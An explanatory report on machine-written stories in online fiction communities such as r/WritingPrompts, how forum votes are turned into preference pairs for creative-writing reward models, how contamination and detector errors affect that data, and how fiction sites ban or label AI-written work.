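# AI-written stories in online fiction communities and their effect on vote-based preference data

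## Story forums, votes and preference data

Online fiction communities are forums where members post stories and other members read them, comment and vote. Several of the best known are on Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums called subreddits. On r/WritingPrompts people write short fiction based on each other's ideas, r/nosleep is for horror stories that everyone pretends are true, and r/HFY is for science fiction that portrays humanity favorably. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, members have also posted machine-written stories, meaning stories written wholly or mostly by a language model. Some communities ban such stories.

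Researchers collect forum votes as preference data, a record of which of two texts people liked better, and use it to train models that score creative writing. These scoring models can then select among a language model's stories or help improve them. An undisclosed machine-written story on a forum can therefore end up in a dataset and influence the scoring model and later machine-written stories. How much harm it does depends on how the forum counts votes and how researchers turn the counts into data.

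### How a prompt forum works

r/WritingPrompts is a prompt forum: one member posts a story idea and others reply with stories. One prompt, for instance, has everyone on earth double in age overnight. A direct reply has to be a story of at least 100 words or a poem of at least 30, and any other remark goes under an automated welcome message. According to Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, a dataset of story comparisons from the forum, r/WritingPrompts has 18.9 million subscribers and has gathered over a million stories.

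Reddit readers with an account can upvote or downvote any post or reply. The score is upvotes minus downvotes, so a story with 12 upvotes and 4 downvotes has a score of 8. Reddit does not give exact counts of each, and The Daily Dot reported that Reddit staff told users the site could not show accurate ones. A score of 8 may therefore belong to a story that nobody downvoted or to one that split its readers almost evenly.

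The score also affects what later readers see. Replies with the highest scores appear first by default, according to the guide *What Is Reddit?*, though readers can sort by newest or most disputed instead. Very few readers vote. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) roughly estimated the share at about 0.25% of daily visitors, but its data did not measure this directly.

In a 2024 report to the state of California, Reddit described moderating as an unofficial, voluntary position. Moderators write and enforce the rules of their own subreddits and do most of the moderation there without the company's involvement, while Reddit's employees enforce a sitewide policy. Judging whether a story was machine-written therefore falls mostly to unpaid volunteers who have other things to check as well.

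### Why researchers want the votes

A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but a story has no single correct answer to check against. Two writers can take the same prompt in opposite directions and both succeed. Fein and colleagues note that experts working from a structured rubric give reliable ratings, but those ratings are expensive to collect, especially at the rate language models produce text. Forum votes already exist in large numbers and cost nothing to produce.

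Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, call such judgments "found rather than elicited". Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments from seven fields, including 96,000 stories from r/WritingPrompts with about 5.7 million votes. They also argue that votes are useful because written criteria miss part of what readers respond to. They trained one model on scores for criteria that people can put into words, such as whether small tensions keep readers interested, and another that also saw the stories themselves. They then measured how often each model ranked a better-voted story above a worse-voted one, where guessing gives 0.5. The criteria-only model scored 0.67 and the fuller model 0.79. Some of that lead came from cues unrelated to quality, and correcting for them lowered the fuller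 model's score towards 0.73, still above 0.67.

Votes don't necessarily reflect quality. *The Language of Approval* (2025) treats a Reddit score as a sign of the community's approval, not as a guarantee that a post is good or accurate. By contrast, *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) selects its story ideas from r/WritingPrompts by score and number of replies, explicitly assuming that strong engagement indicates a prompt's quality. Reddit scores also reflect the approval of a particular group, since the site's users are disproportionately male and Western.

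### From scores to preference pairs

Readers vote on each story separately and aren't asked to compare two. Researchers create a preference pair afterwards by taking two stories written for the same prompt and labelling the higher-scoring one "chosen" and the other "rejected". The prompt has to be the same because stories written for popular prompts get more votes, so a mediocre one can easily outscore a good story written for an obscure prompt.

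Raw scores mislead even among replies to the same prompt, because the replies are posted at different times. Suppose one story is posted at 9 a.m. and reaches a score of 120, while another is posted at 11 a.m. and reaches 40. Readers may have preferred the earlier story, or it may have collected votes for two hours with less competition and then stayed at the top of the page.

Early replies have a large advantage in votes where people have measured it. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (Ye, Grogan and colleagues, 2024) examined 3.16 million replies in Reddit's mental health forums, using GPT-4 to rate their quality. Replies from the first half hour were on average worse than those from the next half hour, yet earlier replies got a larger share of the votes. The paper also simulated readers who arrive evenly over time and vote at random among the replies already there. Early replies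 got more votes in the simulation too, but their lead was smaller than in the real data, which suggests that something beyond extra time was helping them. The likely cause is position, because readers look most at the top of a list and Reddit breaks ties in favour of the older reply. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) found a similar effect in Reddit's lists of posts, where users were about four times as likely to interact with the first post as with the tenth. These findings don't come from fiction forums, and GPT-4's ratings are only one measure of quality, but r/WritingPrompts uses the same voting system.

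The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues released in 2023, includes a pair of replies only if the later one has the higher score. A later reply has less time to collect votes, so if it still scores higher, readers probably preferred it. When the earlier reply scores higher, either preference or its head start could explain the result, so the pair isn't useful as preference data. One line of the dataset's documentation reverses the order, but the documentation's explanation and the data fields both match the rule described here.

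| Posted at 9:00 | Posted at 11:00 | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| score 40 | score 120 | keeps the pair, with the 11:00 story as "chosen" |
| score 120 | score 40 | drops the pair |

The Stanford dataset contains 385,563 pairs from 18 question-and-answer subreddits, on subjects from baking to law. None of the 18 is a story forum, but Fein and colleagues applied its timing rule to r/WritingPrompts and found some evidence that it matters there. A small model they trained on pairs formed without regard to time levelled off at 65% accuracy on their test, while one trained on pairs that followed the rule reached 70%. The two training sets also differed in size and in other filters, so timing does not explain the whole five-point difference.

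The rule removes the most obvious distortion but leaves others. Scores are public, and they influence how readers vote. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* describes an experiment that gave Reddit posts a single upvote or downvote at random. On average, an upvote raised a post's final score and a downvote lowered it. The Stanford team acknowledges in its documentation that its labels may not match how readers would have voted without seeing the score.

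The Stanford team took up to 50 replies from each post. Fifty replies can form 1,225 pairs, and each reply can appear in up to 49 of them. The rule and the minimum scores reduce these numbers considerably, but a single popular story can still appear in many pairs.

### Reward models

A reward model learns from preference pairs to give any story a number that predicts how much people would like it. In the usual design it is a language model with one extra layer at the end that outputs the number. Write r(A) for the number that story A receives. The pairs never state what r(A) should be, only which of two stories won, so training needs a link between numbers and wins. The standard link is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

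P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function turns any difference between two stories' numbers into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal numbers give 0.5, and the further A is ahead, the closer the probability comes to 1. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every story's number would not change the probabilities.

Training adjusts the model to make this loss small, averaged over all pairs:

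loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

Suppose the model gives story A a score of 1.2 and story B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model gives A a 69% chance of winning. If A is labeled the winner, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37 (with natural logarithms), and training widens the gap a little. If B is labeled the winner, the loss is −log 0.31, or about 1.17, and training narrows the gap. This push is stronger because the slope of the loss is 0.69 when the label disagrees with the model and 0.31 when it agrees. When the model already ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label therefore narrows the gap in that training step by more than a correct label would have widened it.

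Researchers test a reward model on pairs held back from training by counting how often it scores the chosen story higher. The Stanford team's larger model did so for 72.8% of the pairs from the team's own data.

A developer can use a reward model to select stories or to train the generator, the language model that writes them. To select, the developer has the generator produce many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, as Fein and colleagues did when they ranked 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. To train, the developer adjusts the generator so that high-scoring stories become more likely. Spangher and colleagues warn that if the reward model gives high scores to poor writing, this training will push the generator towards poor writing.

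Votes can also influence a story generator without passing through a reward model. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) ranks replies from r/WritingPrompts by score and trains a story generator on 25,000 high-scoring ones. The votes determine which stories the generator learns to resemble, while a separate language model judges its output during reinforcement learning.

### What contamination can reach

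Contamination is the presence of undisclosed machine-written stories or automated votes in data that people assume records human readers' judgments of human writing. It can affect the story, the vote, or the label that a researcher computes from the votes, but a problem with one does not necessarily affect the others.

When a member posts a chatbot's story under a prompt without disclosing that AI wrote it, readers may enjoy it and upvote it. Those votes are real even though the story is contaminated. If the dataset matches the story with a human-written reply, the result is a mixed pair. The label for which text readers preferred may still be correct, but it is wrong to describe the data as a comparison between human writers.

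Votes can be fake even when the stories are genuine. Reddit's content policy forbids vote manipulation, but an author can use a script and a set of accounts to upvote their own story. Whether this changes the label depends on the margin. If the later story already leads by 120 to 40, ten automated upvotes make no difference. But if the earlier story has 40 and the later one 35, the rule would have dropped the pair. Ten automated upvotes raise the later story to 45, so the pair enters the dataset with a false label.

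A preference label can be wrong even when humans wrote both stories in the pair and cast every vote on them. If an AI-written story is posted early in the same thread and stays at the top of the page, it draws readers away from the stories below it, perhaps unequally, and this can change which of the two scores higher. This is an inference from how Reddit sorts replies, not a measured effect.

A detector is a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. It can help identify machine-written stories, but it can't show whether the votes were real because it analyzes only text. Its sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags. How far to trust a flag also depends on how common machine-written stories are. If 50 of 1,000 stories are machine-written, a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false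 positive rate of 2% would flag 40 of those 50 and 19 of the 950 human-written stories, so about one in three flagged stories would be human-written.

Datasets built from forum votes assume that humans wrote the stories and cast the votes, an assumption that used to need no defence. The Stanford documentation describes all of its data as human-written. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) uses replies from r/WritingPrompts as its sample of human storytelling and compares ten language models against it. A key limitation that Fein and colleagues acknowledge is their assumption that upvotes carry information about human preferences, but this concerns what votes mean rather than who cast them.

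How safe the assumption is depends largely on when the stories were posted. The Stanford dataset uses only posts from before 2023, so it covers only about a month after ChatGPT's release. CreativePreferences includes later posts. Spangher and colleagues remove notices from bots that identify themselves, but this doesn't catch machine-written stories posted without disclosure. As an example of appeal that written criteria fail to capture, they quote a horror story from r/WritingPrompts about tall, pale, smiling creatures, written in response to a July 2023 prompt. Nothing about the story suggests that a machine wrote it, but its date doesn't rule that out.

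## How machine-written stories arrived and how many there are

By July 2023, machine-written fiction had forced Clarkesworld, a prominent American science fiction and fantasy monthly, to stop accepting stories. The magazine takes submissions from the public, and Quartz put its usual intake at 1,100 a month. Its editor, Neil Clarke, bans people who submit plagiarized or machine-written work, and his published tally of the bans is an unusually clear record of the first months after ChatGPT's release.

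Fast Company Middle East reported that Clarke banned fewer than 25 people a month before October 2022, then 50 in December and just under 120 in January 2023. In February, he banned more than 500 before the month was over. In *A Concerning Trend*, a blog post from the middle of that month, Clarke (2023) reported that 38% of submissions had led to bans. On 20 February, after more than 50 submissions arrived before noon, he closed the magazine to new stories.

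These numbers count bans, so they include plagiarism as well as chatbot text and leave out anything Clarke missed, which he had no doubt included some machine-written stories. Plagiarism had also been growing before ChatGPT existed. Since early in the pandemic, people had been sending Clarkesworld other writers' stories, at first with only the author's name changed and later with the text reworded by software. One submission from 2021 was a mangled copy of "Human Error", a 1956 story by Raymond F. Jones. But plagiarism had led to fewer than 25 bans a month, so it probably explains little of the February total.

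Reddit moderators noticed ChatGPT output within weeks of the model's release, though in answers rather than stories. r/AskHistorians, a forum where historians answer the public's questions, was soon getting five to ten machine-written posts a day, according to Vice's *Reddit Moderators Brace for a ChatGPT Spam Apocalypse*. In February 2023 someone ran a network of bots that copied questions from the forum into ChatGPT and posted the output from many accounts. The moderators banned 75 accounts a day for three days. The network also posted on r/AskWomen, r/AskEconomics and r/AskPhilosophy.

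Someone could use the same method on a prompt forum, since every thread begins with a request that anyone can paste into a chatbot. But Vice did not report such an attack on r/WritingPrompts.

Afterwards the r/AskHistorians moderators saw fewer machine-written posts, which they attributed to their own strictness. Such posts had also become uncommon on r/AskPhilosophy, but a moderator there said the people posting them might have become better at fooling the moderators. Moderators would catch fewer posts in either case.

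### Self-published books and web novels

The story forums have no public tally like Clarke's, so the fullest record of the following years comes from Amazon, where anyone can publish an e-book at almost no cost. In February 2023, *‘Out-of-hand’ flood of ChatGPT-like A.I.-generated stories* (Prakash, 2023) cited a Reuters count of more than 200 Kindle e-books that named ChatGPT as author or co-author. Later authors were less open. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,419 self-published genre novels published between January 2023 and March 2026, and none disclosed whether it contained machine-written text.

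Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the full text of every book through Pangram's AI detector, which divides a text into short stretches and labels each one. It flagged more than a quarter of the stretches in 20% of the books, some but no more than a quarter in another 17.1%, and none in the remaining 62.9%.

The middle group is hard to interpret because a novel contains hundreds of stretches, and even a very accurate detector can wrongly flag one in a human-written book. If the paper's reported false positive rate of 0.04% applied to each stretch separately, a human-written novel of 250 stretches would have about a 10% chance of at least one false flag. A few false flags could not push a novel past the one-quarter threshold, so the 20% figure is much safer. That figure excludes titles that never rose above a very low sales rank. If machine-written books are more common among those titles, their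 share of all books on sale is higher.

Books above the one-quarter threshold made up 12.1% of sales during their launch periods, well below their 20% share of titles. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. Most sold little, but a few sold very well, and the highest-earning book sold 80,431 copies in a year.

A minority of the authors who tried the technology produced the extra books. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 authors after their first book that crossed the threshold for being counted as machine-written. Of these, 385 released another, and 287 of them published faster than before. The most productive quarter of the 385 accounted for 60.5% of the group's later machine-written books. The paper also cites the romance novelist Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names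 in one year and sold roughly 50,000 copies, an average of at most about 250 per novel.

The evidence from web-novel sites, where writers post long stories in instalments, comes from individual incidents rather than counts. Automaton reported that a mostly machine-written fantasy novel won both the Grand Prize and the Reader's Choice award in a contest held by the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis, but later lost its book publication and manga adaptation. The Reader's Choice award suggests that a machine-written novel can appeal to readers as well as judges.

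In June 2026 more than 1,200 Chinese web novelists signed a public letter against "article spinning", in which someone takes an existing story, has software reword it and posts the result as new. *Chinese web writers stand up against AI plagiarism to protect originality* (Ji, 2026) quotes an analyst who says that language models can break down a plot and rewrite the language within seconds. Votes on a spun story would be especially hard to interpret, because readers may be rewarding a human writer's plot and a model's sentences.

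### Why people post them

Clarke thought the people submitting chatbot-written stories wanted money. Some people he had banned for plagiarism complained that they needed it, and he described the chatbot submissions as a "side hustle". He told Quartz that Clarkesworld pays better than most magazines and had ended up on lists that circulate among people looking for quick income. Other editors' experience supported this, since the problem seemed worst at well-paying magazines that accept stories all year. Clarke told Prakash that these people had "absolutely no hope" of selling him a story, but producing one took so little effort that they had little reason to stop trying.

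The same approach can pay on Kindle. Hart has said that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who release a new book at least once a month, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), a summary of a Guardian feature. An author who believes this has a reason to write quickly even if each book sells only a few hundred copies.

Stories on r/WritingPrompts are not sold, and the Reddit moderators who spoke to Vice described other motives. One is karma farming. Karma is the total of votes that a Reddit account has earned. An account with a lot of karma looks like it belongs to a genuine member, so some people build it up with harmless posts and later use the account for spam or worse. Others want to promote a product straight away, as a couple of the posts in the r/AskHistorians attack did for a video game. The moderators also suspected that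 some people were just testing them to see what they could get away with.

None of these moderators ran a fiction forum, so the motives for posting AI-written stories there are partly a guess. Karma farming would easily spread to fiction forums, since it requires only a text that readers like. It also gives the poster a direct interest in votes, which makes such stories a worse problem for preference data than stories that people post and forget.

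Some people post because they enjoy having made something, and they may not think of themselves as deceiving anyone. Brett Schickler, a salesman in New York, had never thought he could be an author until he used ChatGPT to help produce a 30-page children's book in a few hours. He then sold it on Amazon. Automaton reported that the AlphaPolis prizewinner's author wants to keep making works that could exist only in collaboration with AI.

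### What people ask models to write

Most machine-written fiction may never reach a forum. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. The Allen Institute for AI gathered the conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to people who agreed to have their chats published. Gupta and colleagues used a language model to classify whether the user was asking for fiction, based on the opening of each English conversation. They checked the results against their own reading of 300 conversations. The model was right 97% of the time when it labelled a conversation as fiction, and it found 94% of the fiction conversations.

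By this measure, 195,271 of 573,453 conversations, or 34%, asked for fiction. If each user counts only once, the share drops to 7.1%, because 2% of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. The 7.1% figure is a better guide to how many people ask for fiction, and the 34% figure to how much text they generate. If heavy users post what they generate, a few of them could supply most of a forum's machine-written stories.

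About half of the fiction conversations (49%) involved fan fiction (new stories about existing characters), and 27% were sexually explicit, with some overlap between the two. Much of this fiction would suit a fan fiction archive better than r/nosleep. Users also gave detailed instructions. The median first message was 103 words, far longer than a typical story idea on a prompt forum. The models' replies averaged 385 words, which is short for a story but well over the 100-word minimum on r/WritingPrompts. Those replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models can write much longer ones.

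Many users asked for the same story repeatedly. Over several days, one user requested more than 30 versions of a time-travel romance about a news editor named Meredith Lexington. The most active user started almost the same scene from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* thousands of times over several months. Among the top 2% of users, 69% of fiction requests repeated or nearly repeated an earlier one.

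This looks more like private reading than writing for an audience. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some people have become both the author and the only reader of their stories, though they don't know whether users shared them. WildChat's users also aren't typical. They found the chatbot on a site for machine learning developers, and some may have come because it was free and needed no account. So the data shows that people generated a lot of fiction early on, but it doesn't show how much of it they posted.

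### From flagged stories to an estimated share

To estimate how many machine-written stories a forum contains, researchers can run a detector over a sample of its stories, but they then have to correct the flagged share for the detector's errors. If p is the true share of machine-written stories, the flags come from two sources:

flagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate

The first term is the machine-written stories that the detector catches, and the second is the human-written stories that it flags by mistake. Solving for p gives:

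p = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The estimated share of machine-written stories depends heavily on the detector's false positive rate. Suppose a detector that catches 80% of machine-written stories flags 12% of a forum's stories. If its false positive rate is 2%, the estimated share is (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 12.8%. If its false positive rate is 10%, the estimated share is (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 2.9%.

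In this example, errors in the assumed sensitivity change the estimate less than errors in the false positive rate do. With the false positive rate held at 2%, a sensitivity of 95% gives an estimate of 10.8%, and a sensitivity of 60% gives 17.2%. This is typical when machine-written stories are rare, because almost every story in the sample is then human-written and could be wrongly flagged.

The 12.8% estimate also has sampling error. If the 12% came from 200 stories, the margin would be about 6 percentage points either way. With 2,000 stories, it would be about 2 points.

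The best way to measure a detector's false positive rate is to run it on stories posted to the same forum before ChatGPT. Almost no one was posting machine-written stories then, so nearly every flag on a story from 2020 or 2021 is a mistake, and the share of stories flagged approximates the false positive rate for that forum's kind of writing. The estimate is imperfect because a few people may have used earlier language models, and because human style can change over time, particularly if writers pick up habits from the machine-written text they read. But an old sample from the same forum is a much better guide than a rate that a company measured on other kinds of text.

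### Estimates for Reddit and the web

The only yearly figures for a large story forum come from Originality.AI, a company that sells an AI detector. In *174% Increase in AI Content in Popular Writing Subreddits*, Gillham (2024) ran his company's detector on r/nosleep posts of at least 100 words. It flagged 15.09% of posts from 2023 and 41.39% of posts from early 2024. The 174% in the title is the increase between these two figures, which are not corrected for false positives.

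The study's figures for earlier years allow a rough correction. The detector flagged 4.2% of r/nosleep posts from 2020 and 2.7% of those from 2021. Gillham describes 2022 only as a 6% increase. This seems to mean percentage points, which would put that year at 8% or 9%. Eleven months of that year's posts predate ChatGPT, so either the detector made more mistakes on the 2022 sample, or the samples were so small that the figure varied by chance. The study doesn't give the sample sizes.

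A more serious reason to doubt the detector is that it also flagged 30% of r/nosleep's highest-rated posts of all time. The forum was popular for years before ChatGPT, so most of those posts are probably older than the chatbot. If so, the detector was wrong about a large share of the forum's most popular human-written stories. For the detector to be right, machine-written stories would have had to take nearly a third of the list in less than two years.

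The table applies the correction with each of these possible false positive rates and an assumed sensitivity of 80%.

| Assumed false positive rate | Taken from | Estimate for 2023 | Estimate for early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | posts from 2021 | 16% | 50% |
| 8% | posts from 2022, approximately | 10% | 46% |
| 30% | top posts of all time | below zero | 23% |

The share of machine-written posts can't be negative, so 30% can't be the false positive rate for ordinary posts. It may be closer to the rate for very popular posts, which could be more polished and so more like a model's writing. Comparing popular posts with other popular posts avoids this problem. The detector flagged 42% of the week's top posts, which corresponds to a machine-written share of about 24% if the false positive rate is 30%. All the 2024 estimates point to a real increase, but they range from under a quarter to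 a half. Gillham warned that the 2024 sample was small and drew no firm conclusion from it.

Gillham also examined r/Fantasy, where members mostly discuss fantasy books rather than post stories. The detector flagged between 2.4% and 3.6% of posts a year from 2020 to 2022, and 10.9% in early 2024. If the average for 2020 to 2022, 2.9%, is taken as the false positive rate, the corrected share for early 2024 is about 10%. For 2023, Gillham reports 1.1% in one place and 2.4% in another. Neither figure is above the rates from before ChatGPT, so there is no sign of a noticeable number of machine-written posts on r/Fantasy by then.

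More recent numbers for Reddit come from Pangram, which also sells a detector. In April 2026 it released a browser extension that checks social media posts as people scroll past them. By July, users who agreed to share their results had given the company 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words from Reddit and four other sites, according to PPC Land. The detector classed 13% of Reddit texts longer than 250 words as fully machine-written, compared with 3% of shorter ones, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*.

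The sample covers what these users saw. People who install an AI detector may read different subreddits from everyone else, and users are more likely to see a popular post than one that nobody upvoted. Pangram's chief executive told 404 Media that the aim was to find out how much AI content people see. The design suits that aim, but it doesn't measure the share of all Reddit posts that are AI-generated.

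It is also weak evidence about fiction. Pangram's detector classed 11.6% of the posts that start a Reddit thread as machine-written, but 98.1% of replies as human-written, and the gap remained when the company compared texts of similar length. Stories on r/nosleep and r/HFY start their own threads, while stories on r/WritingPrompts are replies to a prompt. The figure for replies doesn't show that r/WritingPrompts is nearly free of machine-written stories, because most replies on Reddit are comments in a conversation, and people have less reason to ask a chatbot for a comment than for a story.

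Pangram states a false positive rate of 0.01%. If that rate holds for long Reddit posts, correcting the 13% figure for false positives would barely change it, and the true share would be higher if the detector missed any machine-written posts. If the false positive rate on these posts were 3% and the detector caught 95% of machine-written posts, the true share would be about 11%. The published results include no sample from before ChatGPT, which could show which false positive rate is closer.

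The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, tested about 490,000 English-language web pages for AI writing (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*). The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and covered January 2021 to July 2026. Pew ran them all through a publicly downloadable version of Pangram's detector. In the four half-yearly samples from before ChatGPT, the detector flagged between 1.04% and 1.09% of pages on .com addresses. This steady rate is a good estimate of the false positive rate, and it makes the later rise hard to explain as detector error. By July 2026, the detector flagged 10% of all pages in a random sample of 10,000.

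Many of the pages in that sample are old. The detector flagged more than a third of the pages published after ChatGPT's release. Similarly, a dataset of stories from ten years of a forum may have a low overall share of machine-written stories even when the share in the latest year is high.

The Pew study covers pages of every kind, so its figures, including its false positive rate, can't be applied to story forums. Before ChatGPT, that rate varied with the type of site, from about 1% on .com addresses to about half that on university ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues, Pew and Pangram all used versions of the same company's detector. If it tends to misjudge some style of writing, all three sets of results could be wrong in the same direction.

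Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of machine-written text on r/WritingPrompts or r/HFY. *Machines in the Crowd?*, an academic study of Reddit, found peaks of up to 9%, but in subreddits that are not fiction forums. Researchers could get a useful measurement for r/WritingPrompts simply by running one version of a detector on around 2,000 stories from each year since 2020 and using the years before ChatGPT to estimate the false positive rate.

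## Bans, labels and disclosure rules on fiction sites

A site's rules partly determine whether an AI-written story stays up and whether anyone can later tell it apart from the rest. Some sites ban these stories. Others reject a story only if AI wrote most of it, require a label, or have no rule about AI.

Reddit lets each subreddit set its own rules on AI-written stories. According to a copy of Reddit's sitewide rules in a US Supreme Court record from the 2023 term, users must follow each community's rules and post "authentic content". Posting an AI-written story in a subreddit that bans them therefore also breaks Reddit's rules. If the subreddit has no ban, it is unclear whether the "authentic content" rule would exclude the story.

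In 2026 Reddit also began offering moderators Rules Hub, an optional tool that uses language models to check whether a post goes against the intent of a subreddit's rule. Moderators choose whether the tool removes a post or only flags it. It has been tested in more than 700 communities (Android Authority, 2026).

### How common AI rules are

In *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025) collected the published rules of more than 300,000 subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. They used a language model to identify rules about AI, after refining its instructions until its answers closely matched a person's. Of the 227,737 English-language subreddits in both collections, 1,348 (0.6%) had an AI rule in 2023 and 2,808 (1.2%) had one in 2024.

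The 1.2% figure understates how often readers come across such rules, because most subreddits are small and fewer than a third had published any rules. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, the share with an AI rule rose from 8.4% to 17.1%.

AI rules were most common in communities where people share things they have made. These communities made up 74% of the subreddits with an AI rule, compared with 52% of those with only other rules. About 57% of AI rules dealt with images or art, while fewer than 7% named text specifically. Roughly half referred to AI "content" in general, which would normally include stories.

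Outright bans made up 55% of the AI rules, bans with exceptions 24%, and disclosure requirements 18%, with some overlap. Large companies rely more on disclosure and labels. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025 and found that 27 described how they handle AI content. Eighteen of them used disclosure or labels, while only five placed special restrictions on AI posts that broke no other rule. General platforms have no single purpose to protect, unlike a subreddit, which can decide that machine-written work defeats its purpose.

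A community without a rule on AI doesn't necessarily welcome it. *AI Rules?* suggests that communities usually write rules after a dispute, so a small forum whose members all dislike machine-written stories may never need one. The study also covers only each subreddit's official rules, but some communities explain their expectations in wikis or discussion threads.

Two University of Washington students repeated the count in May 2026 for r/under_the_algorithm's *Does Your Sub-reddit Allow AI-Generated Content?* (2026). They found AI rules in 706 of 4,335 subreddits with more than 100,000 members (about 16%), and in 35.5% of art and writing subreddits. The overall share is close to the 17.1% from 2024, but the two studies defined large subreddits differently, so the comparison can't show whether the growth has stopped. The project also gives conflicting accounts of whether outright bans had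 become more or less dominant by 2026.

### What individual sites allow

r/WritingPrompts had a full ban by the summer of 2023. That summer Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed 15 moderators of subreddits that restrict AI, including one from r/WritingPrompts. The moderator gave the official position as "you are not allowed to use AI in this subreddit, you will be banned". Some people had argued that ChatGPT was just another writing tool and that banning it was like banning a spellchecker. The moderator disagreed and rejected every use of AI.

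That ban doesn't cover r/nosleep or r/HFY. The NoSleep Podcast, an audio horror show, has a no-AI policy, but it doesn't apply to stories on r/nosleep. Rules change, so a researcher needs to know which rule was in force when each story was posted.

Some other communities have full bans too. SquidgeWorld, a fan fiction archive, does not allow machine-written works, except for fragments in essays, according to *AI generated*, an article on the fan culture wiki Fanlore. Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for people inventing fictional settings, had a ban by 20 February 2023. Its moderators delete AI content whether or not the poster admits to using AI. They send a message for a minor first offence and suspend the user for seven days for a larger or repeated one. The announcement calls this a complete ban, but it permits Grammarly, a popular writing checker, for spelling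 and grammar. It also says the target is AI as the "sole source" of an answer, so it is unclear whether the ban covers partly machine-written answers.

Scribble Hub, a site for web novels, has a narrower ban. In *Update content warnings to include AI usage*, a forum thread from around April 2025, Theresaisnotmenhera quoted the rule, which bars stories "created mostly by AI" but lets authors use AI to help. Theresaisnotmenhera complained that "mostly" was vague and that the site had accepted several stories with a lot of AI-paraphrased text. Another member took the word to mean more than half. On that reading, an author could generate half a story, edit it lightly and get it accepted without telling readers that AI wrote half of it.

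A thread on the fiction forum Sufficient Velocity, *Proposing a ban on AI-generated content*, included a proposal to copy Royal Road, a larger web-fiction site that uses labels. One member quoted Royal Road's labeling policy at length. The site had adopted it after trying to ban stories written mainly by AI and concluding that it could not reliably enforce a ban. Royal Road cited a test in which the best commercial detector was right only 84% of the time.

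Royal Road requires authors to tag a story "AI-Assisted" if they rely heavily on AI to reword their own writing, and "AI-Generated" if they prompt and direct a model that writes the text. They don't need a label for using spelling and grammar tools. The site still requires good quality, and it bars AI text from comments and reviews unless someone is quoting it.

"AI-Assisted" can cover more machine writing than the name suggests. The policy's example is a paragraph that an author asked ChatGPT to refine, after which "the voice and the words of the original author are gone". A story refined this way throughout would have a human plot but almost entirely machine-written sentences, and a researcher who removed only stories tagged "AI-Generated" would keep it.

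Labelling rules vary between sites. Inkitt requires its *AI-Assisted Content Label* on any story that AI tools played a key role in creating. The site Gay Authors requires disclosure of AI-generated creative work but doesn't investigate ordinary grammar tools or brainstorming. It asks members who suspect a breach to report it to staff instead of accusing the author publicly.

Amazon's self-publishing service has required authors since late 2023 to tell Amazon if a book contains AI-generated text, even text they later changed, according to Foster in *Publishing's Thoughts on AI*. Amazon doesn't necessarily tell buyers, so an author can follow the rule and still sell a machine-written novel that looks like any other.

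Archive of Our Own (AO3) is a large fan fiction archive run by the nonprofit Organization for Transformative Works (OTW). In a 2023 statement, also included in OTW's *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, AO3 said that its terms of service did not prohibit AI-generated fanworks at the time. New terms took effect on 19 November 2024, so the statement is good evidence about the rules for works posted in 2023, but not about the rules for later ones.

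### What the rules leave in the data

The table shows what happens to machine-written stories under each kind of rule, assuming that authors either admit to using AI or hide it.

| Rule | Example | If the author admits it | If the author hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | r/WritingPrompts in 2023 | moderators remove the story | it stays, unmarked, unless moderators catch it |
| Ban on "mostly AI" text | Scribble Hub | the site rejects it if AI wrote most of it | it stays, unmarked, if it passes review |
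| Compulsory label | Royal Road | it stays with a label | it stays, unmarked |
| No restriction | AO3 in 2023 | it stays, with a label only if the author adds one | it stays, unmarked |

Suppose people post 1,000 stories to a forum and 150 of them are machine-written. If the forum bans machine-written stories and its moderators remove 60, then 90 of the remaining 940 stories, or 9.6%, are machine-written. If the forum requires labels instead and 60 of the 150 are labelled, a researcher who drops the labelled stories is left with the same share. With no rule and no voluntary labels, the share stays at 15%.

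Real bans and label rules are unlikely to match this closely. A ban may do more than a label rule to discourage people from posting machine-written stories. It also gives people who would have been open about using AI a reason to hide it. The stories that remain will probably differ too. Moderators are most likely to catch clumsy machine writing, so a ban tends to leave the stories that read most like a person's. A label rule leaves the stories whose authors chose not to disclose their use of AI, including some that are easy to spot.

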